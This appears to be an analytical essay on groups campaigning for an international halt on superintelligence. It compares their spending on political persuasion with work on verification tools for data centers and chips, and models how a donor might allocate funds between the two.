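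Most of the outreach in 2025 centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone on Earth. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned, and accepted the loss because it wanted to raise an alarm.

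MIRI's finances then improved. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million in a year-end appeal, then received $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI could now afford a $3 million rack of servers for building verification prototypes. Its 2026 output includes policy memos and a news channel called AI StopWatch. In one memo, MIRI collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures who want to coordinate on AI. These could help persuade Americans who, like Bessent, assume that China would never pause.

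### ControlAI's briefings and advertisements

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, which it expects would slow general-purpose AI significantly. This is not quite a halt, because the ban could still allow some systems more capable than today's. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that "the primary bottleneck" is "basic awareness of the issue". They say most politicians they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction in plain terms.

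ControlAI's staff work like a sales team. They contact lawmakers without an introduction, brief those who agree to meet, and end each briefing by asking them to sign a public statement. Later they ask for speeches, debates and bills. They count the results at every step, so a new graduate on the staff can see whether a different email or presentation works better.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 signatures from British lawmakers on the campaign's statement between December 2024 and May 2026, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three people do this outreach in the UK. Nearly half of the lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed after a briefing. But the statement asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could sign it while opposing both a ban and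 a treaty.

ControlAI's single employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The statement ControlAI asks Canadian politicians to sign comes much closer to calling for a halt. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, signatories call on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence. ControlAI therefore asks for verification but leaves others to engineer it.

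Miotti and colleagues also explain how they would spend $50 million a year. They would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and six to brief state legislators, and match their British campaign in every other G7 country. About $16 million would go to advertising, which would buy about 1.8 billion views at a typical price of $9 per thousand. The plan includes researchers to draft laws and agreements but describes no spending on verification technology.

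ControlAI hopes to have two million supporters within a year at this budget. About 2% of its current subscribers contact their lawmakers when asked. At that rate, one appeal would produce 40,000 responses, or about 90 per House district if supporters were spread evenly. A congressional office would probably notice that many, especially if ControlAI concentrated on a few states.

### Protests and open letters

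PauseAI is a federation of national groups that want a global pause in AI development, enforced by an international agency. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on protests, conferences, volunteers and contact with politicians. It leaves draft treaties and enforcement details to groups such as MIRI because it does not think writing them is its main strength.

PauseAI UK's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly (PauseAI, 2026). About half of them came with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms AI already causes. A year earlier, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people. It estimates very roughly that its protests double in size every seven months. Even at that rate, a march of 300 would take almost seven years to grow to a million.

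PauseAI UK's more hopeful scenario depends on a serious but survivable AI accident. The accident frightens millions of people, a million of them march on Westminster, and the prime minister promises to open negotiations. One reader put the chance of this at about 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep growing by a 10% chance of such an accident and a 10% chance that the government responds. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, replied that the government would be much more likely to respond after an accident, and put the chance of an accident at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the result would be 7.5%.

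PauseAI US, which is independent of the federation, divides its work among the media, local groups and grassroots lobbying. It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. It wants a treaty but expects to do most of its good by making milder safety measures more acceptable. That matters to a donor who cares only about a halt, because PauseAI US could succeed by its own standards without achieving one.

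PauseAI has also published an undated roadmap for the wider organization, with spending plans for budgets up to and above €1.2 million. At each budget level it would add organizers, advertising, media staff or support for national groups, and it would spend nothing on verification.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, is best known in this debate for a March 2023 open letter in which it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not stop. Miotti and colleagues praise a later FLI statement but say that no statement since 2023 has been signed by both leading scientists and the heads of the top AI companies. Two FLI leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, testified at the Canadian parliamentary hearings that followed ControlAI's briefings.

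### The people who build verification tools

Hardly any of the verification prototypes come from groups that campaign for a halt. Some come from companies, such as Amodo Design and Lucid Computing. It is unclear how many of the 50 or so people in technical verification are alignment pessimists. MIRI's researchers are, but the Institute for Progress, which wants more verification work, does not want pacing to become a pause.

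People who do not want a halt have other reasons to build verification tools, such as enforcing export controls or showing customers that their data are safe. A campaign group could therefore consider verification essential and still leave the work to others who already have laboratories.

Not many more people work on persuasion than on verification. ControlAI, MIRI's communications team and PauseAI UK together employed fewer than 25 people when they last gave figures. FLI and PauseAI US would add to that number, but quite possibly more people work full-time on technical verification than on persuading politicians to stop AI.

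The table combines the groups' own figures with the verification grants that Baker and colleagues reported. "Gap" means missing information, not zero.

| Organization | Staff or budget | Division of work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $8 million projected for 2026; about 7 communications staff; governance headcount: gap | 40% outreach, 28% research, 32% operations; verification share: gap | The world must stop the race, and officials need workable plans |
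| ControlAI | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025; budget: gap | Nearly all persuasion (estimate) | Decision-makers and the public do not know about the danger |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | Nearly all persuasion (estimate) | Public concern needs organizing before it can affect policy |
| PauseAI US | Gap | Media, local groups and lobbying; shares: gap | A bold demand makes milder measures easier to accept |
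| FLI | Gap | Open letters and testimony, among other work; shares: gap | Gap |
| Funders of verification hardware | $4.1 million in grants in 2024; a 2025 program of $2–10 million | Mostly verification | Gap |

### What the campaigns have achieved

ControlAI has the clearest results. On January 29, 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked for the debate, began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors put forward a proposal, drafted with ControlAI's help, to let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. If Parliament passed it, Britain would have some of the legal powers needed for what MIRI calls an Off Switch.

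Sobel went further in September with a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK and restrict the steps leading to it. ControlAI wrote the bill (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a domestic ban the first step toward an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills without government support rarely get enough parliamentary time to become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

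The letter to Burnham is much better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement, because signatories had to back a specific bill. They were still only about 5% of Parliament, and none of them could commit the government. lgonza found at least 530 recorded meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

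lgonza also compares ControlAI with other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most resource-efficient. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The last column below uses lgonza's figures to calculate how much staff time each campaign spent on Parliament for every signature.

| Campaign | Signatures | Months | Staff working on Parliament | Staff-months per signature |
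|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 0.3–0.5 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 0.4–0.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 1–2 |

ControlAI collected signatures faster than Zero Hour but used about as much staff time for each. That is still impressive, since climate change was already a familiar issue and extinction from AI was not. But staff time per signature is a poor guide to whether a campaign will change the law. The Big Ask used several times as much staff time per signature and was followed by the Climate Change Act of 2008.

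US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would require the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. It comes closer to a halt than anything else American legislators had proposed, but Trump could veto it.

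It is hard to say how much credit campaigners deserve for the bill. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and its British bill and the American one both restrict "precursors" of superintelligence. But Roll Call does not credit any campaign group, and Sanders mainly cited AI leaders' admissions that they might lose control. Not all organizations worried about superintelligence support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

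Nobody has shown that these campaigns changed public opinion. The groups count views, marchers and messages, which measure activity. For example, the more than 200,000 messages that ControlAI's supporters have sent to lawmakers came from about 30,000 people. MIRI says some members of Congress told it that the book had influenced their thinking. It also said in late 2025 that it was too early to judge the book's effect and that it needed to hire someone to find out which arguments worked.

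PauseAI UK may have changed one company's behavior. In August 2025 it organized a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a couple of months after the letter it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release. Google could have planned to give this access anyway.

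Verification work has produced prototypes and many papers, but governments have done little with them so far. MIRI's Aaron Scher has spoken to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about verification. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections have thus entered the political debate, but Khanna did not mention any particular method.

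### Do the groups spend according to their beliefs?

The campaign groups' spending matches what their leaders say. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, wrote in September that "governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*), and ControlAI spends its money on telling governments this. PauseAI US says its lobbying and protests are meant to show officials that they can cooperate because "the will and the ways are there". PauseAI UK says countries could enforce a pause because so few companies make advanced chips.

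Groups that favor a halt agree that verification is ready, but their agreement is weak evidence because PauseAI UK relies on MIRI for enforcement details and the others have not published comparable research. MIRI spends more on outreach but keeps a research team working on enforcement, which fits its doubts about parts of its own proposed treaty fairly well.

ControlAI's forecast shows how easily a campaigner can overlook verification. Miotti and colleagues estimate a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say these numbers come mostly from gut feeling, a basis that one reader of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* considered too weak for such a prominent claim. They list six things that would have to go right:

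1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its cost estimates, such as the price of advertising, turn out to be about right.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments act on the risk of extinction and do not get distracted by other worries about AI.
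6. Major powers join the ban and try to enforce it, or a coalition is strong enough to deter those that stay out.

If the six were equally likely and independent, each would need about a 68% chance for the total to reach 10%. The list mentions enforcement but has no separate item for whether inspectors could catch cheating. If the chance that they could were only 50%, and the other estimates did not already account for it, the total would fall to 5%. Miotti and colleagues may have assumed, as MIRI does, that determined governments would solve this problem, but a donor should ask whether they did.

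The list also shows that the campaigners can do little about political will in Beijing. ControlAI concentrates on the G7 because it is confident that voters and lawmakers can influence those governments. It hopes China will decide that joining a ban is in its interest. If China does not, ControlAI would rely on a powerful coalition to deter it. None of the outreach these groups report is aimed at Chinese leaders, even though a halt needs their consent. Joint research such as that of Shih and colleagues reaches Chinese specialists more directly, so verification work may also help build political will.

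#### Skills

Differences in skills probably explain much of the split. Briefing a politician takes patience and a clear explanation, and ControlAI has found that people with no policy experience can learn to do it. Building a network tap that a hostile state cannot fool requires specialist engineers. PauseAI UK could not contribute much hardware even if it thought verification was the main obstacle, because one rack of advanced servers costs more than twenty times its annual budget.

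ControlAI's preference for results it can count also favors persuasion over verification. It can count the briefings that produce a signature, whereas an engineer might work for a year before learning that a monitoring device has a fatal flaw. A manager who rewards monthly progress will tend to choose briefings, regardless of whether political will or verification is the bigger obstacle.

MIRI's skills explain its choice less well. It had spent two decades on technical research and could have put most of its effort into verification when it scaled back alignment work. Instead it built communications and governance teams at the same time, which is better evidence that its leaders think persuasion is urgent.

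#### Donors

Donors do not seem to have pushed MIRI toward persuasion. When MIRI appealed for money in 2025, it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. About 350 people gave $1.8 million of the $16.3 million it raised, and nearly 90% came from large gifts and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a discussion of the appeal, MIRI said it wanted supporters who would let it try unusual things without justifying each one in advance. Moskovitz's gift shows that at least one very rich donor was willing to fund MIRI after it changed direction.

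PauseAI UK has much less freedom. Its parent organization could pay its costs only until the end of June 2026, and the group had no other money when it published its appeal. An organization in that position has to keep doing what its supporters already like.

#### Legal limits on lobbying

US tax law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. Under one common test, a charity with MIRI's budget of $8 million could spend about $550,000 a year on lobbying. Educating the public about a danger does not count toward the limit unless it urges people to support particular legislation, so a book tour is usually unaffected. PauseAI US is also a charity subject to these limits. ControlAI has chosen a legal form that allows unlimited lobbying, but its American donors cannot deduct their gifts.

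These rules might explain why a charity would publish a book rather than hire lobbyists, but they cannot explain why it would neglect verification, because charities can spend as much as they like on research.

#### Research as part of persuasion

Some research on verification is also meant to persuade. A senator who has never seen a workable treaty may reasonably not take a proposed halt seriously. MIRI wants to give concerned politicians plans they can use immediately. ControlAI drafts laws and agreements partly to show lawmakers that governments could do something about the danger.

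Detailed plans could also protect a movement from people who want to use it for something else. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an appeal for PauseAI, one commenter passed on a worry that more skillful political actors might take over public support for a halt. For example, AI companies could set up a sham safety body and get it an exemption for "safety research" that let them continue while their competitors had to stop. The commenter mentioned the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain American railroads but the railroads may have used to suppress competition.

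A PauseAI organizer replied that the movement could defend itself with a clear demand and careful policies, and would rely on allied groups to draft the policies. Verification specialists can tell more easily than protesters whether an exemption for safety research would let a company train a more capable model, so a movement that wins the argument for a halt would need their help to get one that stops development.

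## How to decide where the next dollar or researcher should go

Suppose a donor who wants a halt has a million dollars to give. To choose between funding verification and funding persuasion, the donor needs to estimate how much the money would improve each, and how much that improvement would raise the chance of a halt.

In a simple model, W is the chance that leaders in both countries become willing to halt before it is too late, and V is the chance that adequate verification is ready when they do. A halt needs both, so its chance is W × V. The table assumes that the donor's money could raise either V by 0.1 or W by 0.02. All the numbers are illustrative.

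| W | V | Chance of a halt | Gain from raising V by 0.1 | Gain from raising W by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Persuasion does twice as much good as verification in the first case, but verification does more than seven times as much good as persuasion in the second. Because the two chances multiply, money does the most good when spent on whichever chance it raises by the larger percentage. A gain of 0.02 raises a chance of 0.05 by 40%, but a chance of 0.3 by only about 7%. With these possible gains, verification is the better choice whenever W is more than a fifth of V.

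The nearest published forecasts are for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown. Friedman reports that its individual authors give it a 3–15% chance. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. These forecasts cover will and verification together, so if V is 50%, they imply that W is between 6% and 40%. That range includes the model's tipping point of 10%, so the forecasts do not settle the choice. A halt takes more will than Plan A, so its W should be lower, which favors persuasion.

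### When each kind of work helps the other

The model treats W and V as separate, but verification may create will by removing an excuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that effective verification has helped bring about agreements before. In the first case above, a project that raised V from 0.5 to 0.6 would do as much good as persuasion if it also raised W by 0.8 percentage points. A donor would struggle to measure such a small effect, and it would not occur if leaders had another excuse ready, as American opponents of a test ban did.

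Persuasion can also raise V, because frightened governments may accept cruder checks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they believed inspections were necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe. If a campaign raised W from 0.05 to 0.07 and fear also raised V from 0.5 to 0.6, the product of V and W would rise by 0.017, compared with 0.01 if V stayed at 0.5.

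Crowding also matters, because the first grants in a field usually fund its best projects. Suppose a second million spent on persuasion raised W by only 0.008. In the first case, the first million should still go to persuasion, but the second should go to verification, because it would add 0.007 there and only 0.004 if spent on more persuasion.

### Will that arrives suddenly

The model also leaves out time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a disaster that makes both governments willing to halt, that their willingness lasts one year, and that the tools take two years to build. If engineers start now, the tools will be ready in time to help after any disaster that happens more than a year from today. The chance of at least one disaster between one and five years from now is 34%. If the engineers wait for a disaster before they start, they will finish a year after the governments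 are no longer willing to halt.

A disaster creates political will only if leaders draw the right lesson from it. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, lists three conditions for this. Officials must already believe that such an event would show that AI is dangerous, quickly recognize that it has happened, and see an obvious next step. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, met these conditions poorly. Most of the policymakers CeSIA's head met afterwards thought only about cybersecurity, and some asked whether the news was just hype.

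Persuasion therefore also has to start early, but its effects may fade before anyone can use them. If half of the officials a campaign convinced left office or changed their minds each year, only 25 of every 100 would remain after two years. The CeSIA post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Verification tools also lose value over time, as better algorithms make dangerous training possible on smaller clusters.

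Avoiding a permanent loss has what economists call option value, because it keeps a choice open for people who may want it later. Barnett of MIRI lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Type of problem | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, algorithms and dangerous models | 1 | 4 | 5 |
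| Politics | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the pattern makes sense. A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind, but nobody can undo the discovery of an efficient way to train models. A country also couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

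Barnett warns that governments may be unable to tell when they are reaching the point of no return, and recommends that they take cheap precautions while they still can. They could track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and steer small buyers toward renting chips in large data centers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) likewise recommends that governments build their capacity to act while avoiding overregulation in the short term.

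Most of these precautions depend more on officials than on engineers. A donor who mainly wants to protect V might therefore do best to fund lobbying, as long as the lobbyists ask for a chip register as well as a halt.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint of AI. He thinks a large coalition of willing countries could use compute controls to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He also thinks those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

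Carlsmith is much less confident about a halt lasting decades, because algorithms would keep improving. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would do so in about four and a half years. Countries that could not check each other's research might all continue it in secret, even if they all feared the result.

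The main obstacle may therefore depend on how long the halt needs to last. Willing governments could probably manage a three-year halt with checks on compute. A thirty-year halt would require them to verify restrictions on research, which nobody knows how to do well, and to stay willing throughout. Friedman reports that Plan A gives its agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk stayed the same in the second decade, 27% of such agreements would survive twenty years intact.

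Resuming development raises another barrier. Within one country, a company can show a neutral regulator evidence that a new model is safe without revealing its methods to competitors. An international regulator would need staff whom both governments trusted, and the United States would assume that some of them worked for Beijing. Any algorithm they leaked could help a secret project and shorten the time the halt could safely last. The countries could avoid this by approving nothing, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt with no plan for ending it.

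He also warns that restraint can do harm. An international body strong enough to stop AI development could become a dangerous concentration of power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries. A badly run halt could provoke a backlash, or let chips and algorithms accumulate until development resumed in a rush.

Waiting has its own risks, because people keep dying of things that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts the background death rate at 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1% a year. By this rough accounting, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Someone who puts that risk at 50% should find the first few years of delay easy to justify, but the case for a thirtieth year would depend on whether researchers were still making progress.

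The W × V model leaves all this out because it treats every halt as equally good. A lawyer who designed inspections that were harder for a government to abuse might make a halt better without changing W or V much.

Carlsmith opposes putting all effort into restraint, because alignment research could help whether or not a halt happens. A pessimist might reply that such research is unlikely to succeed without the extra time a halt would provide. But someone who puts the chance of a halt at 2.5% should at least compare a grant for verification or persuasion with one for alignment.

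### The case for verification first

Supporters of putting verification first argue that leaders can change their minds in a week, while engineers may need years to build and test a monitoring system. In the discussion of *Our current big stupid*, a post about preparing for much wider agreement on the danger, one participant said that much of the AI governance community works only on policies that are already politically acceptable. If so, few people are preparing for the situations in which a halt is most likely.

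The work also looks affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. A government could easily pay that, but it would first need a working design. In the same interview, he urges people who understand hardware to build monitoring devices now and find out where they fail.

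The best objection comes from Friedman, who says *AI 2040* mistakes technical legibility for political feasibility. A plan can explain exactly how inspectors would work without making anyone more likely to admit them. If the probability of political will (W) is 0.01, raising the probability of adequate verification (V) from 0.5 to 1 adds only half a percentage point to the chance of a halt. Leaders frightened enough to shut down their data centers might not need most of the new tools anyway.

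### The case for persuasion first

According to the CeSIA post, 40 current members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it. That number has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023. At the same rate, half of Congress would be discussing them about 15 months later. By the post's count, only about three members have gone much further, with bills on advanced AI. That leaves many members to persuade, and according to the post, winning over 100 to 1,000 influential people could change policy.

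In a post, CeSIA's head argues for a large shift of effort toward advocacy. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and CeSIA's head would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates for every researcher. The current ratio is weak evidence against funding verification, since most of those researchers work on other subjects. CeSIA's head also argues that basic verification is already good enough to start with, and that political will is unlikely to grow fast enough by itself. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and its head acknowledges the conflict of interest.

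The most serious objection is that persuasion can backfire. An official who learns that superintelligence is near may decide to build it first. The CeSIA post discusses researcher Richard Ngo's related warning that raising awareness without concrete proposals can encourage racing and the founding of new companies like OpenAI. If a campaign convinced ten senior officials that AI would soon be extremely powerful, and six of them concluded their country had to win the race, W might fall.

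Campaigners may also find it easier to convey AI's power than its danger. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out that anyone can explain a nuclear weapon in one sentence, whereas the danger from superintelligence is abstract and easy to dismiss as science fiction. AI's benefits are already visible, because it helps people write software and discover drugs. A donor should therefore ask whether a briefing impressed officials and also what they want to do after it.

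### The case for both

A halt needs both political will (W) and verification (V), so a movement that neglects one wastes much of its work on the other. Suppose W and V both start at 0.1, and each of ten grants can raise either one by 0.02. If all ten grants go to persuasion, the chance of a halt is W × V = 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If five go to persuasion and five to verification, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

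But this example assumes that small grants produce steady progress. A monitoring system that is four-fifths built might catch nobody, and one briefing might not be enough to change a minister's mind. A donor who splits a small budget between the two could achieve neither. Such a donor would often do better to fund one properly and leave the other to someone else, so spending on both is better advice for the whole movement than for each donor.

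People should also consider what they are good at. A chip security engineer might do nothing for political will as a mediocre lobbyist, but could improve verification by finding a flaw in a monitoring device. A skilled campaigner should usually work on political will, even if verification seems slightly more important overall.

### How shorter timelines change the answer

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The last chance for a halt could come earlier. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, which may come years before AI becomes superhuman. He also argues that short timelines count against plans that take a long time to pay off.

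Recent evidence makes short timelines plausible but does not establish them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps mainly in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* explains that limited compute or diminishing returns could hold progress at its current rate, but that a sharper acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

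The table gives the chance that a project finishes before the point of no return, assuming that the chance of reaching that point is the same each month until it is reached. The second column is based on an even chance of reaching it within two years, and the third on an even chance within ten years.

| Time to finish, with an example | Even chance within two years | Even chance within ten years |
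|---|---|---|
| Six months: a draft interim deal | 84% | 97% |
| One year: the fastest monitoring devices | 71% | 93% |
| Two years: devices that have survived hostile testing | 50% | 87% |
| Five years: a mature system for checking data centers | 18% | 71% |

To be worth the same as a six-month project, a five-year project must be almost five times as useful on the short timeline, but only 1.4 times as useful on the long one. If the two timelines are equally likely, the five-year project has a 44% chance of finishing in time, so it may still deserve some money.

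Short timelines favor faster work, such as briefing senior officials rather than building a mass movement, and preparing to shut down data centers rather than designing new chips. Because a shutdown needs little new technology, short timelines also shift the balance somewhat toward persuasion. Longer timelines leave time for secure hardware and a broad public campaign. They also give algorithms more time to improve, so a donor who expects a long wait should also support early chip tracking.

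### Evidence that should change the allocation

The model's first case, where W is low, seems closer to the present because neither government has offered to halt. An alignment pessimist could reasonably put most new money into persuasion today while still funding the verification work that takes longest. Several developments should change that split.

| Observation | Where to move effort | Reason |
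|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing negotiate a halt, but the talks stall over inspections | Verification | Leaders are willing, and better checks could close the deal |
| Officials ask for inspection plans and nobody can supply them | Verification | The demand has arrived before the tools |
| A monitoring system survives a serious attack and neither government changes its position | Persuasion | Inadequate tools were probably not the main obstacle |
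| A frightening AI incident leads only to new cybersecurity rules | Persuasion | Officials did not connect the incident with losing control of AI |
| Briefings make officials keener to win the AI race | A different kind of persuasion | The present message is lowering W |
| A large donor enters one field | The other field | The best projects in the first field may already have money |
| Someone trains a nearly leading model on a cluster small enough to hide | Research controls and an early shutdown | Monitoring large data centers will soon be less useful |

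Another summit statement about keeping AI under human control should hardly affect the decision. If either government invited the other's inspectors to confirm that even one large data center was switched off, that would be much better evidence of willingness to halt, and verification should then get a larger share of the next grant.
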